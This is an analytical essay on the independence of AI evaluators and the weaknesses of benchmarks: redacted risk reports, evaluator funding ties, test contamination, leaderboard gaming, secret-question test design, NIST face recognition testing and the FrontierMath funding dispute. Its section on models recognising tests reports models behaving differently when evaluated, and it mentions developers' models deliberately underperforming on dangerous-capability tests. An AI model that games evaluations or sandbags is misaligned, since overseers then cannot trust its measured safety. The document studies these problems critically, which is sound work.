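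A developer's choice of words can have a similar effect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

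The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to the threshold. This is one of the better-documented cases of a developer's decision changing what outsiders learned, though it doesn't establish a motive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence as open to several interpretations, and says that the evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about how to combine it.

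Readers cannot settle the matter themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Redaction on this scale is avoidable. METR stated that, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report noted.

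### Money, careers and friendships

An evaluator with full access and freedom to publish might still go easy on friends, former colleagues or a future employer. Much of the recent argument about this concerns METR. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing testing groups too close to the leading companies. Critics have also objected to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many people in the movement think AI could cause human extinction.

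METR's funding rules are stricter than most. It relies mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. But METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of AI companies' models.

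In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026) argues that accepting free tokens worth millions of dollars is incompatible with financial independence. Some free use is hard to avoid, since testing a model requires running it. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, which makes them a benefit it could lose.

Gyges also traces the funding further back. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's donor, are investors in Anthropic. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR emerged. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research institute. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. A grant through an intermediary gives an investor much less control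 than a direct payment would, particularly when the recipient has many other donors. Still, the ICML study's map of direct funders could easily miss this kind of connection.

METR has disclosed many of the personal ties itself. In a passage that Gyges quotes, it says that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Gyges compares METR with accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited.

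AI companies and safety officials defend these ties on the grounds that the field is small. They told Curi that the research community has always been close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating their models. This explains why the ties exist and why excluding everyone who has them would mean losing qualified evaluators, but it doesn't show that the ties are harmless.

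*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps similar connections among the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations that includes METR. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. METR's test for a conflict of interest is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman accepts this test but doubts that the field as a whole would pass it. People would probably not accept an inspector of oil companies who was funded by a charity of oil investors. Regulators have good reason to care about public trust, but these connections could look bad without having changed the result of any evaluation.

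The Forum's written rules require evaluators to disclose whether anyone on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor. As Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, this misses people who have just left a company or are about to join one. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that an evaluator on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, while the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". A former OpenAI employee also worked on METR's report on four companies, including OpenAI, and the disclosure form did not mention the earlier job.

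The rule is too narrow, and extending it to cover recent jobs and pending offers would take very little effort. But Bak-Coleman learned about the job discussions from METR's own disclosures, so METR had revealed more than the form required.

The social and ideological criticisms also imply opposite biases. Friendship with Anthropic's staff might make an evaluator more lenient, while a strong belief that AI could cause a catastrophe might make the same person readier to see danger. Someone could have both biases, for instance by fearing AI in general but trusting one company to handle it responsibly. METR twice disagreed publicly with Anthropic's account of its research risks in 2026, which suggests that METR was not simply protecting a friend, though an evaluator with no ties to the company might still have been harsher.

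Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in larger, well-established industries, and relies on conflict-of-interest policies to protect their judgment. METR has avoided taking payment from developers, but it still depends on them for access and free tokens.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, proposes relying less on the evaluator's character. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might escape human control, so it is too early to demand that anyone "verify" a company's safety claims. Publishing the evidence would let other people reach their own conclusions instead of trusting an opaque judgment. It would also make the evaluator's friendships matter less,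 if the company did not redact the evidence.

### The developers' case

Developers have a substantial reason to keep control of testing, since they know their systems best. The Frontier Model Forum argues that internal teams have deep knowledge of their models and how they built them, and that outside assessments can complement internal testing but not replace it. Few outside organisations can test rigorously and securely. An evaluator without the right expertise might miss a dangerous ability or raise a false alarm.

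Internal teams can also test a model while it is still in training, when it is easiest to change course. Anthropic, for example, publicly warned about Claude Opus 4 three months before its release. In September 2026, OpenAI identified six new safety incidents and offered a public procedure for reporting such cases. A company determined to hide bad news would have done neither, but both disclosures were voluntary. Henry Papadatos, executive director of the safety organisation SaferAI, told Axios that relying on companies' goodwill was not enough.

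Developers also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Anthropic argues that some information about its safety work could help malicious users, and that other information, such as how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive. It proposes to show this material to outside evaluators, who would publish their reasoning and as much of the evidence as they could.

These arguments are good reasons for developers to run tests, but much weaker reasons for only developers to interpret the results, and the Frontier Model Forum does not claim otherwise. Its report describes outsiders repeating a company's most important tests, checking whether a hacking exercise measures real attacking skill or just puzzle-solving, following the argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe, and applying their own methods. A government could accept everything the Forum says about expertise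 and still require those checks.

### What would prove capture

Proving capture does not require an incriminating email, but it does require evidence that the result would have been different if the company's interests had not affected it. A mistake that happens to help the developer is not enough, and neither is a friendship. Useful evidence would look different for each kind of influence:

| Decision | Evidence that the developer's interests affected it |
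|---|---|
| Which risks to test | Records of staff dropping a planned test after early results looked bad |
| Who evaluates | A pattern of developers not inviting critical evaluators back, across several companies |
| Access and time | Refused requests, with dates, where the company gave the same access to a friendlier evaluator |
| Elicitation | A much higher score when outsiders test the same model, and signs that the developer knew it had stopped early |
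| Threshold | Dated drafts in which the threshold moved after the results came in |
| Publication | A full list of completed tests in which the unpublished ones are mostly unfavourable |
| Personal and financial ties | Evaluators with ties reaching milder conclusions than evaluators without them, from the same evidence |

Public documents contain little of this information. A checklist that Staufer and colleagues proposed for evaluation reports would help with several rows of the table, but the companies hold the records of abandoned tests and earlier drafts.

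The comparison in the last row would be the easiest to arrange. A company could give the same confidential evidence to two teams, one with close ties to its staff and one without, and have both write their conclusions before seeing each other's. One disagreement would prove little, since researchers at METR and Anthropic found the same evidence hard to interpret. If the teams were equally expert and the one with ties consistently reached milder conclusions over many comparisons, that would be strong evidence of capture, even if everyone had been honest.

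## How published tests are gamed and wear out

When a test is public, outsiders can rerun it and check the scoring, which makes a misleading result harder to hide. But developers can also prepare their models for it, either on purpose or by accidentally including the questions in the huge collections of text they train on.

### Contamination

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways for test questions to get into training data. Developers copy web pages in bulk, including the pages where researchers post their benchmarks. Blogs and teaching materials repeat the questions and explain the answers. Datasets for teaching a model to follow instructions can contain similar questions. And some developers add the questions to raise their scores. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that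 testing a closed model also exposes the questions, because the evaluator has to send every one to the developer's servers, where the company can record it.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found direct evidence of contamination in base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into assistants. The study gave four base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, continued with other questions from the same test and their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, this way, including a misspelling in the original. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%.

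The study then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking as wrong every question that the model had reproduced. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last, while the other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score dropped from 100% to less than 4%, which is surely too low. The correction can also miss questions that a model has seen and benefited from but cannot recite. The result is good evidence that ERNIE's lead was unreliable, but not that it was the weakest of the four or that Baidu contaminated it on purpose.

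*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much a model's score rises when it has seen a test's answers in training. The experiment used 2,048 new multiple-choice programming tasks whose right answers could not be worked out from the question. Singh trained pairs of copies of two open models, giving each copy in a pair the answers to a different half of the tasks, so that for every task one copy had seen the answer and the other had not. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Almost all of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks, so developers cannot solve the problem just by deleting exact copies of test questions from their training data. The tasks were artificial, so the effect on a real benchmark could be larger or smaller.

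Contamination can also make the errors in a test more damaging. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 to replace the original SWE-bench, which contained many faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all recite the original solution, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. OpenAI also re-examined 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59% of them. In one, the scoring program required a function name that the problem never mentioned. A model that saw the solution in training can supply that name and pass where an equally skilled model would probably fail.

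The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model without inside knowledge would have been unlikely to score much above 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI has an interest in which tests people use because it competes on them, but it published examples that others can check.

### Tuning a model to a known test

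A developer can raise a model's score without using the test questions, by training the model on similar ones, copying the answer format or working out what the graders reward. This may make the model better at the underlying work, as practice papers can help a student learn the subject. If it doesn't, the score should fall when someone changes the test slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment by Lo and Lo that altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. The success rates of two Chinese models fell, from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The altered tasks may be harder, which would explain some of the drop.

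Kimi K3.1 Pro also seemed to have learned scoring rules that it should never have seen. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and does not specify how high or low each voice may go. When asked to list its instructions, the model included the four vocal ranges that the hidden scoring program checks. It stated hidden rules while solving nine of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so in one. The individual cases are uncertain, because an AI judge made these counts and a model trained on some music could guess typical vocal ranges. But Schaeffer and Räuker, whose work this part of the study repeated, found that the model kept following a hidden rule even after they edited the task to contradict it, which a lucky guess would not explain.

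### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard created in 2023, has no fixed questions. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method in which a model of strength *a* beats a model of strength *b* with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*). Beating a strong opponent therefore counts for more than beating a weak one, and the Arena can rank two models that have never been paired if they share opponents. The scores work like chess ratings, and a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time.

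*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, as they disclose. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions anonymously and could choose which result to make public. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories in that period.

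Suppose that all 27 versions are equally good. Each score is the true level plus a random error, because only a limited number of people vote on each version. The errors average out to about zero across all the versions, but the company publishes only the highest score, which belongs to the version with the luckiest error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of 27 scores will on average be about two standard deviations above the true level. Singh and colleagues ran an experiment in which scores had margins of error of roughly ±20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. The expected gain from luck alone would then be:

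| Equally good versions tested | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Expected gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to LMArena's leaderboard twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly objected that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. Two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But noise of this size makes it worthwhile to test many versions and publish the best.

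LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also disputes the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new users vote. That gain implies random errors about half as large as those in the experiment, perhaps because there were more votes. On LMArena's figures, luck would add about 10 points, rather than 20, to the score of the best of 27 versions, which could still move a model up a place or two.

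LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any developer may submit such models, and that it helped Cohere test nine of them in 2025. It argues that larger companies submit more versions because they develop more.

New votes remove the effect of luck but not real differences between versions. LMArena thinks it is useful for developers to find out which version people prefer, but a version might please the Arena's voters without being better at anything else. Meta's leaderboard entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised for human preference, not the version people could download. LMArena wrote in a statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and updated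 its policies.

### Unequal access to the Arena's data

The Arena also gives companies data they can use to tune their models, because each contest sends a user's request to the developers of two models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of the contests, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. The Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it.

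LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that open models account for 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. The figures differ mainly because the lower one covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings it to about 39%.

Singh and colleagues estimated the value of Arena data by training three versions of a small model, with none, 30% and 70% of the training examples drawn from the Arena. They tested these on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, with another AI model judging the answers. The three versions beat a rival model in 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons. On MMLU, which has little to do with the Arena, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so the experiment cannot show how much a company would gain on the real leaderboard.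 The experiment is still good evidence that training on Arena data can make a model better at Arena-style requests without making it better in general.

The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 it has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the developer tested the model anonymously before release, and has kept the label until enough new votes arrive. It also filters out votes from users who seem to vote arbitrarily, and publishes a list of retired models. But its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions, see the results and the users' conversations privately, and withdraw a version. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result permanently and to set a public limit on private versions, such as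 three at a time, but the policy does neither. The new label addresses lucky scores, but companies can still use private tests to tune their models to Arena's voters.

### When top scores stop separating models

A test can lose its value without any cheating. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level that seems achievable. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the gap's standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance. The index is near 1 when the gap is tiny compared with the noise and near 0 when it is large. The paper counts a benchmark as highly saturated at 0.7 or above, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 language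 benchmarks studied, 29 reached that level.

This count depends heavily on one assumption. To stop very large tests from dominating the analysis, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of 10,000 questions as though it had 100, and adjusted the others in the same way, which exaggerates the noise and makes benchmarks look more saturated. With other adjustments, about four in five benchmarks moved to a different category, usually a neighbouring one, although their order changed little. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the trend was weak enough to be due to chance. The four benchmarks with hidden questions were no less saturated than the public ones, though four are too few to prove much.

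Saturation can be good news, since it may mean that models have mastered the task. Top models can also be hard to tell apart when they still have plenty of room to improve, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. For example, on the visual reasoning test Humanity's Sixth Sense, Scale Labs scores Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4 ± 4.2 and GPT-6 Astra at 53.6 ± 4.1, so their ranges overlap.

Developers usually respond to saturation by moving to harder tests. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores for MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Several leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU, so another high score would reveal little. But a developer could also drop a test to hide a weakness, and either way outsiders find it harder to compare new models with old ones. Newer tests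 may not separate the leading models either. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their headline scores were too close to show which was more useful, as Lambert notes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*.

A regulator can still use a saturated test to identify models above a fixed score, but not to tell how far above it they are. *The Benchmark Ceiling* adds that contamination tends to affect easy questions more, because hard ones circulate less widely. Most of the useful information may therefore come from a few hard questions, and it can be lost in the overall score.

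### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a particular problem for propensity evaluations, because the results may not apply to ordinary use if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognise evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This does not show that the models acted on the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which studied 37 open models, argues that "evaluation awareness" covers several distinct abilities and that safety claims based on benchmarks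 can mislead unless they specify which ability the researchers measured.

In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem describe reasoning models that sometimes change their behaviour when they detect a test. A model might look safer than it is because it concentrates on passing, or more dangerous because it complies more readily with a harmful request when nothing real seems to be at stake.

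Familiar public tests may be easier for a model to recognise, because it may have read the questions, and articles about them, during training. This is plausible but not established. Researchers are still working out how to measure evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues found that the ranking of models could depend on which model had produced the examples of ordinary use.

### Questions too dangerous to publish

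In biology and computer security, publishing detailed questions could help someone cause harm. A test that separates experts from amateurs has to cover the steps where amateurs fail, so the questions would reveal those steps to an attacker and the answer key would explain how to get past them. A hacking test based on an unfixed software flaw would reveal the flaw. A test based on old flaws is safer to publish, but models' training data probably already includes descriptions of them.

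Contamination is also more serious when a test covers dangerous material. Mathematics questions that leak into training data mainly make scores misleading, but detailed questions and answers about weapons may teach the next model that material. If a safeguard test is published, a developer could train its model to refuse exactly those prompts without protecting against similar ones.

The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out the most hazardous material, which makes it safer but a less direct measure of the danger. A test can instead include such material and keep its questions secret, but outsiders then have more trouble finding mistakes in them. The argument for secrecy covers only questions and answers that would help an attacker, which rules out much of biology and computer security because it is already in textbooks. It does not justify hiding who ran a test, how many attempts the model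 had or how the evaluators chose the threshold.

### What public tests still do well

Outsiders can repeat a public test without asking permission. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* independently reran two recent studies and got broadly similar results, which makes those findings more credible than a single company's report.

Criticism of a public test also accumulates. Researchers released SWE-bench in 2023, and a year later software engineers reviewed 1,699 of its problems to produce SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI gave up on that set too, it recommended another public test, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. This took years, and people relied on flawed scores in the meantime, but if the tests had been private, outsiders might never have learned of the flaws.

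Public tests make it easy to compare many models, including those from universities and small companies that would struggle to arrange a private assessment. Akhtar and colleagues could study 60 benchmarks largely because others had already published the scores. A regulator could use such scores to choose which models to examine more closely, since a mistake at that stage would do less harm than a mistake in the final release decision.

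## Publishing a test's design while keeping its questions secret

Developers can prepare their models for test questions they have seen, but outsiders can't check a test they know nothing about. Truong and colleagues try to solve both problems by keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the formula that turns the marks into a total. The design is the statement of what the test should measure and the evidence that it does.

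For a test of practical laboratory knowledge, the designers might publish the list of skills it covers, the reasons for choosing them, and a study of whether people who score well also perform better in the laboratory. Outsiders could then dispute whether the test measures anything important without seeing the questions.

Scoring doesn't fit neatly into this division. Truong and colleagues count scoring formulas and thresholds as content, which would make them secret, but they also want designers to explain how they derive the scores. Hiding the formula may make sense for a leaderboard, because developers can tune their models to a published one, but it makes much less sense for a law, because companies need to know what the law requires. A regulator could publish the formula and the pass mark and hide only the questions and answers.

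### Why secrecy can reduce gaming

The theoretical case for secrecy comes from economics. Truong and colleagues treat testing as a Stackelberg game, in which the designer first chooses a test and the developer then decides where to put its effort, based on what it knows about the test.

Suppose a safety score combines results in biology and computer security. The developer has ten units of effort, and each unit adds one point in the subject where it is spent. If the published weights are 80% for biology and 20% for security, the developer should spend everything on biology, for a score of 8. If the designer instead announces that a coin toss will decide which subject gets the 80%, a developer that spends everything on biology will score either 8 or 2, which averages 5. Splitting the effort equally guarantees a score of 5, so a developer that dislikes risk will work on both subjects.

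Truong and colleagues cite a similar 2018 model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, in which random weights can beat the best published weights if the people being judged dislike risk and know better than the judge which tasks they find easy. Braverman and Garg (2020) studied scores that vary between attempts, as they would if each attempt drew different questions from a hidden pool. They found that the best trade-off between accurate scores and wasted effort requires some randomness.

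These results depend on the developer wanting to avoid risk. In the example, a developer that doesn't mind risk has no reason to split its effort, because both plans average 5. If such a developer finds biology slightly easier, it will go back to working only on biology. A large company that expects to test another model in a few months may not care much about one unlucky score.

Secrecy can also backfire. Truong and colleagues describe a finding by Ghalme and others that hiding a rule can make judgments less accurate when the judge doesn't know what people think the rule is. Bechavod and others found that people who share information within a group can work out a hidden rule better than people outside it. By analogy, a company that had tested dozens of models on the same hidden questions would know more about those questions than a newcomer.

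The argument also assumes that developers respond to a test by gaming it. If a published test of safeguards leads them to build better safeguards, secrecy could remove a useful incentive. Publishing the design should preserve some of that incentive, because developers would still know which skills are tested. But all of this is theory, and much of it is about people responding to algorithms. Truong and colleagues don't measure how much less developers game hidden tests.

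### Five tests compared

Truong and colleagues compare five tests that draw the line between public and private in different places.

| Test | Are the questions secret? | What is public about the design? | Main difficulty for AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, a US college entrance exam | Yes | Specifications and validation studies | A person forgets most questions, but a company can record them all |
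| HELM, from Stanford University | No, apart from some medical items | Almost everything | Developers can train on the questions |
| SEAL, from the data company Scale AI | Yes | The general method and broad categories of task | Scale AI also supplies training data to developers |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors supply new ones | The voting and ranking method | Developers can tune models to the voters |
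| NIST's face recognition tests | Yes | Procedures, measures and detailed results | They cover one narrow task |

The SAT has the most thorough evidence that its scores are valid. The College Board, which runs it, publishes studies of how well scores predict college grades for different demographic groups. An equivalent study for a biological-weapons test would have to measure whether a model's score predicts how much the model helps a real novice make such a weapon, which is much harder and more dangerous to study.

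HELM covers 42 scenarios with seven kinds of measurement, including accuracy and fairness, and publishes both the questions and the models' answers, so anyone can check a disputed score. Scale AI keeps SEAL's questions secret, which protects them better from contamination, and tries to exclude models that may have seen them in earlier tests. But the questions may resemble the training data Scale AI sells, which would help its clients even if they never saw them. Outsiders can't easily check this because they can't see the questions.

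Hidden or fresh questions prevent only some kinds of gaming. Chatbot Arena has no fixed answers to memorise, but companies still tested many versions of their models and published the best.

### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST's face recognition testing programme is the closest working precedent for a standardised government test of AI with secret questions. It has tested both prototypes and products on sale since 2000, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). Route Fifty's *Who is It?* (2002) reported that the 2002 round had 16 sponsors, including US law enforcement and defence agencies, and government bodies from Australia, Canada and Britain. Many of these sponsors had reason to want face recognition that worked, but were not selling it.

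NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* opens the tests to any organisation and specifies how the software must work. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, describe what happens next:

1. The developer signs an agreement and sends NIST its finished software.
2. NIST checks that the software gives the same output on NIST's computers as on the developer's.
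3. NIST measures its speed, then runs it on photographs that the developer has not seen.
4. NIST publishes the results in a report that also covers other developers' software.

NIST does not supply training photographs, and the software may not learn from the test photographs or contact any outside server. If NIST catches software trying to do so, it stops all of that developer's tests and deletes the developer's reports. Developers can submit new software only once every four months, partly to limit how fast they can tune it to the test. Because the test photographs never leave NIST, it can use them again.

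The rules also make it hard to hide a bad result. NIST's main results page lists only a developer's two latest algorithms, but the older reports stay in a public archive. However, NIST does not post results for software that is too slow to finish, though it may announce that the software failed.

The main measures are the rates of false non-matches, where the software fails to recognise two pictures of the same person, and false matches, where it mistakes two different people for the same one. NIST reports these rates for particular population groups as well as overall. In December 2019 it published a study of demographic differences in nearly 200 algorithms, described in NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. A trade group soon used the findings to argue against bans on the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report*. Both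 sides had better facts because the error rates were reliable, but those facts could not settle whether the police should use face recognition at all.

Virginia has gone further and written the test into law. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) describes the state as the first in the US to require a NIST evaluation of face recognition for police use. Under the Code of Virginia, an algorithm must find at least 98% of true matches on at least one relevant NIST dataset. It must also show "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups, and vendors must supply new NIST benchmarks every year, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2022). The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) applies these criteria to the approved algorithms.

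The criteria set no limit on false matches, although software can find more true matches just by accepting weaker resemblances. A false match can lead police to investigate an innocent person. NIST measures both false matches and missed matches, so lawmakers could have set a limit for each.

The programme now has a different name and was still publishing results in March 2026, when Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported on newly tested software. It has lasted more than 25 years, far longer than most AI benchmarks remain useful.

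### Why general-purpose AI is harder to test this way

A face recognition test has clear right answers because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. A general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice and plan an experiment, and no pair of error rates can describe its performance on all these tasks. A government would need many separate tests and a reason for choosing each one.

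NIST also tests software as the developer delivers it, because customers generally use it without further training. Someone testing a language model has to choose the prompt, the tools and the computing time.

The biggest practical difference is that face recognition companies hand over a complete working program. Developers of the most advanced AI models rarely do this, because anyone who obtained a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) could run it without the developer. The tester usually has to send the questions to the developer's computers instead, which NIST's rules prevent.

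A face recognition company wants the highest possible score, whereas an AI developer may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge. NIST's safeguards protect against inflated scores but would not reveal a program that was deliberately underperforming.

### What happened with FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The problems were new and unpublished, and leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25%. The same day, a new version of Epoch AI's paper thanked OpenAI for its support, which was the first the public knew of OpenAI's involvement.

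*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that the mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and that most thought only Epoch AI would use them.

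Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and wrote that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that OpenAI had a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems. Later that month, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's role. Epoch AI had asked for that permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. The contract had not prevented Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

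Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, called OpenAI's presentation of the result "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Other critics pointed out that a company that promises not to train on the problems could still run many experimental models on them and keep whatever changes raised the score. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide o3's development, but outsiders had no way to check.

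The 50 reserved problems were supposed to allow an independent check. Besiroglu's apology gave the impression that they already existed, while Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote that his team was still preparing them. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would own and see even these questions, though not the solutions. This objection is serious because a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, so a rich company could pay people to solve all 50.

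There is still no good evidence that OpenAI's access inflated its score. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported that Epoch AI released its own results in April 2025, and that they were lower than OpenAI's. The publicly released o3 solved about 10% of the problems. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests several innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI may have given the model better tools or more computing time, and it used 180 problems while Epoch AI used 290.

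A harder set, Tier 4, allows a more direct comparison. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20 and their solutions. Over two attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 (11%) and five of the 20 (25%). If access had helped a great deal, the model should have solved a larger share of the 28. But with only eight solved problems, the comparison could easily miss a smaller advantage.

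As of December 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and still has exclusive access to part of it. Readers now know about the conflict of interest, which is an improvement, but OpenAI's competitors don't have the same access. Epoch AI handled a later payment better. When xAI paid for a test of Grok 4, Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish its findings. It published a Tier 4 score of 2%, which connection errors may have lowered.

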